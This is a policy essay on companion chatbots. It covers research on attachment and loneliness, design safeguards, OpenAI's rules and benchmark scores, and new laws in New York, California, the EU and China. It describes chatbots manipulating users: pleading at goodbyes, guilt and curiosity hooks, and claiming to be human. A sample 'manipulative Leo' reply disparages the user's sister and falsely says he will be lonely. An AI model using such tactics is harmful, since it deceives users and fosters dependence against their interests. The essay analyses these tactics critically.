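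The best evidence that such a ban would help is the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm versions of a chatbot made people more attached than cold ones. But the versions differed in many ways, so we can't tell how much the claims of feeling contributed. Ferrario and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of many experiments, which found that humanlike cues in text chatbots have only a small effect on how socially people respond. Removing a few phrases would therefore probably make little difference to the average user.

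It makes sense for operators to start by forbidding companion chatbots from claiming to need the user. A line like "I get lonely when you're out" gives the user someone to look after. Companions seem to relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, so operators could keep most of the benefit without such claims. The chatbot could still say "That sounds like a horrible day", which comforts the user and asks for nothing.

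Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, proposes an agent that would seem to have a mind without making any emotional claims it can't support. Cochinescu runs the companion app on which the idea would be tested, and so has an interest in its success. The proposal is that language models seem flat because they lack four kinds of behaviour:

- **Time:** the agent has a daily rhythm and returns after an absence.
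- **Truth:** it admits doubts and mistakes.
- **Entropy:** it has a consistent character without repeating itself.
- **Love:** it is partial to one particular user.

The agent would, for example, write first or send an afterthought. Users could limit or switch off unprompted messages and delete the agent's record of the relationship. Operators shouldn't offer the agent to people in acute crisis or with signs of compulsive dependence.

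Cochinescu also suggests a "transparency-collapse test". Researchers would compare users who have a feature with users who don't, and explain to half of each group how the feature works. If it makes the agent seem to have a mind only to users who haven't heard the explanation, the operator should abandon the feature. The paper contains predictions but no data from users.

The test would catch tricks that depend on ignorance, but a harmful design could easily pass it, as Cog might have with the children at MIT. An agent that singles out one user and behaves as if it has been away also implies much that it never states. It would tell fewer falsehoods than today's companions, but people might become as attached to it, or more so, because it is designed to make them attribute an inner life to it.

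### Goodbyes, breaks and time limits

The simplest measure is for the chatbot to let users leave without pleading with them to stay. The wellness app Flourish shows that this is feasible, since it never pressed users to stay in the farewell audit. The measure only removes pressure, so it doesn't help people who don't want to say goodbye.

Break prompts are one measure against overinvolvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced "gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions". *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists more intrusive designs from other software. One interrupts after 20 minutes to ask whether the user wants to continue. Others make people watch a breathing animation, look at their own face through the phone's camera or rotate the phone three times before an app opens.

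Such delays can work on phones. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with 280 people in which a short wait, with the option to cancel, cut how often they opened an app by 57% over six weeks. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank over two weeks.

These results may not carry over to companion chatbots. Delays should help more with compulsive checking than with attachment, because someone who opens an app out of habit may be glad of the chance to close it, while someone who has looked forward to a conversation all day will sit through the breathing animation. Break prompts should come from the app rather than the character, since a message like "Take a break, I'll be waiting for you" also encourages the user to return.

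A time limit is harder to ignore, although a determined user can switch to another app. Parents or operators can set limits for children. Adults can set their own, and the app could make them wait a day before raising one, so that a late-night wish for another hour is less likely to override a decision made earlier.

Usage limits should not cut off someone in distress. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, tells them never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user needs mental health support. An app can suspend its limit while it helps the person contact someone for support.

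### Pointing users towards other people

In a study described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

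This result supports steering users towards other people, but the researchers had given each student a person to text, whereas a companion chatbot that suggests calling a friend offers only advice. New students are also surrounded by others who want to make friends, unlike a housebound man of 80.

Steering users toward other people probably works better when it is specific. If the user has mentioned a sister, the companion could ask how she is or help write her a message. For a user who has no one to contact, the operator could offer a way to meet others, such as a local group or a telephone befriending service. The companion should first respond to what the user has said, because someone who describes a miserable day and immediately hears about the value of friendship will reasonably feel that the companion is trying to get rid of them.

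### Limits on memory and persona

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had little effect on attachment over a month. Erasing more of a companion's memory, as some designers would, would therefore take something useful away from users and might not reduce attachment. Users should be able to see and delete what a companion has stored, which protects their privacy whether or not it affects their attachment.

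The case for limiting warmth is stronger. Attachment in the trial peaked at a level of warmth a little above that of a typical 2025 model, so companies could expect less attachment if they made their models somewhat cooler. Reducing warmth would not stop people from confiding in chatbots, since participants' comfort in sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50.

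The evidence for limiting how an agent communicates is weaker. Fang and colleagues found that assigning people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice had no significant overall effect on dependence or loneliness. Ferrario and colleagues found little research that connects the effects of humanlike cues to concrete design guidance, so companies that want to remove the riskiest cues have little evidence for identifying them.

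Setting such limits at the start is kinder than imposing them later, when users may miss what is taken away. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told a companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you", and was disappointed that they had stopped.

### Judging products by wellbeing

A company can adopt all these measures and still undo them by promoting whichever version of its companion people use longest, since hours of use are a poor measure of whether it is good for them. Asking users whether they enjoyed a conversation isn't enough either. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatting to a bot may make people feel better about the conversation but also leave them lonelier, which a star rating at the end of each chat would not have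 shown.

Companies already try out new versions on a random group of users. A month later, they could ask both that group and other users how lonely they are, how often they see friends and whether they are glad of the time they spent with the companion. They should look separately at the users who are doing worst. People in crisis may not answer, and a company has an interest in good results, so outside researchers should have access to the data.

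OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is better than a promise that doesn't specify what to optimise for, but OpenAI decides which time on the site counts as beneficial.

### OpenAI's rules and how models score

The *Model Spec* is stricter about emotional reliance than about honesty. Under the heading "Respect real-world ties", it forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. Neither the businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor their users can override this rule. If a user says they feel lonely, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say it wishes it could hold them. If a user confesses romantic feelings for the model, the sample reply says these are fine as long as the person doesn't withdraw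 from what matters in their life. Another fixed rule bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, and its sample reply tells a user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough.

A business can override the default rule against lying with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a business doesn't want people to know that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, so Fred says it isn't sure. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a model that could never say anything false couldn't play a character in a story. But operators should make sure that no instruction can stop a bot from answering honestly when someone sincerely asks whether it is human.

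OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets stricter rules for teenagers. The model should not engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18 or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to turn to parents, teachers or other people they trust. It should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

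OpenAI says that its rules are partly a target, so tests are needed to show how well its models follow them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on emotional reliance, in which another model checked whether ChatGPT's replies broke the company's policy. The August 2025 version passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, and part of the gain may come from selecting the old model's worst cases. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among teenagers.

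Outside researchers have reported less favorable results. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 368 prompts based on how people talk to companion chatbots. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. A warm reply may be what a grieving person needs, but the imbalance suggests that the models seldom set boundaries unless pushed.

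*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. It tests, for example, whether a model challenges the user, or leaves a problem unsolved for a while, at the right times. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive and a user choosing a companion after a ten-minute trial would probably prefer them.

All these tests measure what models write. A model that scores 97.6% follows OpenAI's policy on difficult prompts, but finding out whether fewer people depend on it would require studying its users over time.

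### Before a companion changes or disappears

An operator can change or end a companion chatbot overnight, whereas human relationships often fade gradually. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on the psychology of grief to ask how designers could make such endings safer. Bankruptcy could cause such an ending. Phillips reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026, and worries that the company's records of intimate conversations, some of them with very young users, could be sold.

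A responsible operator would announce a change weeks ahead and say exactly what will be different. It would let users keep a copy of their conversations and delete the company's copy, leave the old version running for a while if it can, and tell people where to find human support. The character shouldn't plead with users to keep it running. There may be no money for any of this in a bankruptcy, so the operator should set some aside while business is good.

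Nobody yet knows which of these steps helps most. Advance notice gives people time to prepare but also to dread the day, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial most of the growth in sadness came in the last week. Researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that people given a companion for a study may grieve when they lose it at the end.

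### One goodbye, written three ways

Suppose Nora's aunt has been talking for two hours to Leo, a character on a companion app. She says she is going to bed because she is seeing her sister in the morning. Then she hesitates and asks whether he'll be lonely.

| Version | Leo's reply to the goodbye | Leo's reply to her question |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | "Already? I was just about to tell you something. And your sister never listens to you the way I do." | "A little. I'll sit here in the dark until you come back." |
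| Cold | "Session ended. Reminder: you are talking to an AI system, not a person." | "I am a language model. If you are experiencing emotional difficulties, please contact a professional." |
| Acceptable | "Sleep well, and have a lovely time with your sister." | "No. I'm a program and I don't run between our chats, so nobody's waiting up. Stay out as long as you like." |

The manipulative Leo first tries to make her curious, then speaks badly of the person she is about to see. His second reply is worse, because he answers her sincere question with a falsehood that gives her a reason to come home early.

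Everything the cold Leo says is true, and he doesn't pressure her to stay. But she already knows what he reminds her of, and in his second reply he treats her kind question as a symptom instead of answering it. She may feel foolish for asking, and if she looks for a friendlier app, she may find the manipulative Leo.

The acceptable Leo ends the conversation in one line. He mentions her sister because she did, and doesn't lecture her about seeing more people. He drops the fiction only when she asks something that could affect what she does tomorrow, and he tells her that the answer means she needn't hurry back. He makes no general claim about whether machines can feel, since it's enough to tell her that the program isn't running while she's away.

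## What the law now requires

In New York and California, an operator can probably still offer Nora's aunt the manipulative Leo, as long as it makes clear that he is a program. From 1 January 2027, offering him to Nora will be illegal in New York. Most of the new American rules similarly require operators to tell all users that the chatbot is a program, but give only children much protection from how it behaves.

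Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine, must not manipulate them, and in some places must limit features that make users emotionally attached. None of the laws below makes companies their users' fiduciaries.

| Law | In force | Who it protects | Highest penalty | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users | $15,000 a day | No express right |
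| New York's S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | $25,000 per violation | No |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties to known minors | None set | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | Yes, for actual harm |
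| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Everyone | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | No, but they can complain to an authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Everyone | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No, but they can complain to an authority |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with more for minors and the elderly | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and suspension of the service | They can complain to the provider |

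### Disclosure

New York has the simplest rule. Under the section reproduced in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear when a conversation starts, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and then at least every three hours while the conversation continues. Someone who talks to a companion for seven hours should therefore see the notice three times, even if they already know what it says.

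The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition combines these three behaviors, a company that removed only the unprompted questions could argue that it no longer had to give users notice.

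According to the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), California's SB 243 requires an operator to give a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that they were talking to a human. An app that calls itself an AI companion on its first screen may not have to give adults any further notice. The Nastia character that claimed to be "fully flesh and blood" is a harder case, because a reasonable person might believe the claim despite the label.

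An operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the companion is an AI, and must remind the child of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. But SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, deletes these duties. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces them with a notice in language suited to a child, which the operator must repeat "periodically" in long conversations. The replacement starts on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no date of its own, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, since most new Californian laws start on 1 January. Operators in California might therefore owe children no reminders for six months.

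Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. Providers needn't disclose this if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious. The article doesn't require them to repeat the disclosure.

Repeated reminders probably don't help attached users much, so it matters little that the EU and California don't require them for adults. A more serious limitation of all three rules is that they correct the belief that the companion is human, which few long-term users hold, but not the belief that it gets lonely. An operator can comply with all three and still let Leo tell a user that he will sit in the dark until they come back.

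### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU Act prohibits some manipulative systems outright, whatever the operator discloses. Under its first paragraph, a regulator would have to show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
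3. The person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can count as manipulative even if it picked up the technique in training. The word "purposefully" in the ban therefore does not necessarily excuse a company whose model learned by itself to plead with users. That seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid the ban by not checking what its model had learned.

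The harm requirement is the main obstacle for a regulator. In the farewell experiments, a guilt appeal kept users in the conversation for a few extra seconds, which nobody would call significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of how months of such messages affect users, and nobody has that evidence yet.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies whatever technique the system uses, which makes it better suited to protecting children, but it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness isn't listed, and although one could argue that being housebound and friendless is a social situation, a company would certainly dispute that.

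Californian lawmakers avoided most of this by naming the behaviour. Under SB 1119, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
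- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising the child out of proportion to the context.

The operator has to take reasonable measures but doesn't have to succeed every time. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a particular message harmed anyone, but a child who sues has to show actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

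The clause about breaks is particularly useful because it covers the curiosity hook. A chatbot that says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" discourages the child from leaving without claiming to have feelings.

### Limits on attachment itself

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes further than any of these American rules. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes it as the first state law to ban certain companion features for minors outright. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

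The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve categories. Eight are mainly about the relationship between the child and the machine:

- suggesting that it is a human or living character, or "experiences human emotions"
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
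- flattery
- asking about the user's emotions, or commenting on them, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceiving minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature
- any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once the attorney general has identified it by regulation.

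The other four cover promoting self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; and sexual material.

The law applies to nearly any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts systems for a business's internal use. It also exempts systems for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics.

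The attorney general enforces the law. The New York State Senate's original text of the bill, from January 2026, would have let injured individuals sue, but the legislature dropped that provision.

The evidence supports some categories better than others. Kirk and colleagues' trial found that warmth makes people more attached, so restricting simulated emotions has some basis. It also found that memory made little difference over a month. New York nevertheless restricts memory, and California's SB 1119 turns it off by default for children, though there may be other reasons, such as privacy.

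SB 1119 also requires push notifications to be off and limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place for a teenager whose parents have no linked account.

China regulates attachment in adults too. The Carnegie Endowment's commentary on the draft rules says that Chinese policy discussions often cited the American case against Character.AI, and that an official standards body had already listed dependence on humanlike products as a risk. Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. The translated text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) defines the services covered as those that imitate a person's character and ways of thinking and communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

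Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules that bar providers from catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence, or damaging users' real relationships. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that the content comes from an AI and tell them after every two consecutive hours how long they have been talking. When any user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not try to keep them talking.

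The measures exempt education services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, such as a program that marks fractions exercises. They might cover a teachable agent that begs a child to come back tomorrow.

These rules don't forbid an adult from having an AI boyfriend. But Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were winding down their companion features as the start date approached, and many users grieved. The fines are tiny for such companies, so the more likely reasons are the threat of suspension and uncertainty about how to comply, since it is difficult to prove that a popular companion doesn't induce dependence.

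### Twelve American states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all twelve.

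All twelve state laws require operators to disclose that the companion is an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including by referring them to crisis services. Operators usually can't offer a companion in the state without such a procedure. Several laws also forbid companions to pose as mental health professionals.

All of the laws except Rhode Island's law and New York's 2025 law add protections for minors. These ten laws generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and engagement tricks such as points and rewards. Replika's relationship levels and daily rewards could violate these rules if the app admitted children.

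Some states are stricter on particular points. Washington will forbid companion chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, including adults. Connecticut will forbid a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, and its list of these interactions is broader than those in other states. Colorado and Georgia will require companies to make some effort to estimate users' ages, though Georgia's requirement depends on the risk of sexually explicit content.

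These laws require chatbots to be honest with adults and refer them to crisis services, but give adults little protection against manipulation. The count predates S9051B and SB 1119. Since then, New York has gone from having no special rules for minors to having some of the strictest.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known cases rely on older and more general laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika in February 2023 and announced in May 2025 that it had fined Luka, the app's maker, €5 million under EU privacy law, rather than for making users emotionally attached. The authority found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, gave them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no way to check their ages, although it said it excluded minors.

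In January 2025 three American groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, complained about Replika to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. They alleged that Replika's maker, Luka, advertised deceptively and designed the companion to make users emotionally dependent. The complaint asks the FTC to act but doesn't establish that Luka broke the law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that such scrutiny shaped the bills that followed.

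In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits that families had brought over harm to minors, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. One concerned a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed an emotional relationship with a chatbot before dying by suicide. The Carnegie Endowment also mentions that settlement. A settlement may compensate a family, but no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death, so other companies learn little about what the law requires of them.

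State governments have also begun to sue. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that Kentucky's attorney general brought the first state case against a companion chatbot company. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If that case succeeds, it may do more for adults than most of the companion chatbot laws, because consumer protection law already covers adults.

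### One message under three laws

Suppose a user says goodnight and the companion chatbot replies, "Please don't leave, I'll be lonely." The table shows how the main rules would apply once all are in force.

| Place | To a 15-year-old | To an adult |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Illegal | Legal if the operator has properly checked the user's age, and otherwise illegal |
| California | The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Legal, if the operator gives any notice it owes |
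| EU | Illegal only if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | The same, but harder to prove |

In New York, the message breaks at least two of the twelve rules, because it suggests a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. It probably also implies a personal relationship. Brinsa notes that the law covers what a system does "at any point" in an interaction, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, thinks it is unclear whether a single unexpected message is enough. Until the end of 2026, the operator owes the 15-year-old only the notice and the crisis procedure, as it does every user.

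In New York, an operator can't rely on an adult's statement that she is over 18. Unless it has checked her age in an approved way, it must treat her as a child.

In California, the message counts as discouraging a break and claiming an emotion. An operator that had tested for such replies and blocked nearly all of them might have a good defence if one got through, but an operator that had written the line into the character's instructions would have none. SB 1119 also lets operators give every user the child protections instead of checking ages, so some adults will get them too.

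In the EU, one such message would almost certainly be lawful under Article 5, even if the user were 15. That could change if the companion sent it every night to a boy who was missing school from lack of sleep. The EU's general ban on unfair commercial practices may be easier to apply, because it doesn't require significant harm.

Chinese law treats adults best here. A companion chatbot may not keep talking to obstruct users who have asked to leave, whatever their age and whether or not the message harms them. This seems the right rule for adults everywhere, because it doesn't limit anything they have chosen and it covers messages that use curiosity to keep them talking. New York's list may miss those messages because it concentrates on feelings.

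### Free speech and breadth

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, as a ban on chatbots' opinions does.

One reply to the free-speech objection is that these laws regulate a product. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Florida case declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, and the settlement left the question open. A better reply is that governments have long been able to stop companies from making false claims to customers, even if the chatbot's output is speech. "I'll be lonely" is a false claim if the program doesn't run while the user is away, and it is meant to keep a customer.

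That reply is a much stronger defense of the ban on simulated emotions than of the ban on opinions. A 17-year-old who asks which of her two essay drafts is more convincing wants an opinion, and giving her one does not deceive her.

The complaint that the law is too broad is also strong. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". One of the forum's examples, according to Brinsa, is "I'm proud of you for telling me that". A chatbot that wrote this to a child might be encouraging or illegally flattering them. The computer industry association CCIA (2026) asked for a veto partly because it said such vagueness would discourage companies from offering young people useful AI. It wanted the law to protect only children under 13, which would have excluded Nora and the age group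 in which companion use is already common.

The law is broad enough to cover teaching agents. A generative tutor that talked about its own friends and feelings, like the fictional robot in the Chicago trial, would break it. So might a tutor that plays Cleopatra in a history lesson, or one that says "As your tutor, I'd start with question three", since this implies a professional relationship. Pupils would lose little if tutors couldn't invent feelings, because the Chicago trial found no clear benefit from them. But nothing suggests that a chatbot playing Cleopatra makes children dependent, and the law has no general exception for schools.

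The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, reports that more than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill. Its supporters had reason to write it broadly, because a model can express neediness in many ways and a narrow list of forbidden phrases would be easy to evade. California's wording deals with the same problem with fewer drawbacks. Its rule against praise "disproportionate to the context" still allows "I'm proud of you", and because it requires reasonable measures, companies needn't worry about every stray sentence.

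Such processes cost money. *AB 2023*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a sister bill, records a complaint that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups, while a children's advocacy group thought the bill too weak. SB 1119 exempts operators with under $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032. The exemption helps startups, but it probably also covers many of the specialised companion apps that most need an audit.

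### Age checks

To identify the children they must protect, operators have to ask adults to prove their age too. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version of the bill and raised privacy and security concerns. These concerns are serious for companion apps, since few people would want their identity documents stored beside their intimate conversations.

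S9051B addresses some of this by requiring operators to offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that doesn't need a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. These precautions are sensible, but users have to trust companies to follow them.

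An adult who refuses every method gets the version for children, without the companion's affection or its memory of anything personal from the day before. That is a real loss for someone like Nora's aunt, and she bears it for the sake of other people's children. The restriction seems justified for romantic companions, which are the most likely to harm a teenager, but it's harder to justify for a general assistant that a woman uses to keep track of her medication.

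### Losing support

The most worrying objection is that the laws could leave some children worse off. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Hochul as saying that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends. Some of those children have no other friends to talk to. The trials give this objection only limited support, because they studied adults and found short-term relief but no lasting benefit. A chatbot can also make someone feel heard without claiming to love them, and S9051B does not stop it from responding kindly to a child who describes a horrible day.

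The restriction on memory is more dangerous. In another Future of Privacy Forum example, which Brinsa retells, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. The same would apply if a boy said on Monday evening that he wanted to die and asked on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet. Connecting the two messages might save his life, but S9051B restricts the use of information about a user's mental health after twelve hours and makes no exception for emergencies.

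California's SB 1119 excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of persistent memory, so a chatbot there could still make the connection. New York's legislature could fix the problem by adopting the same exception.
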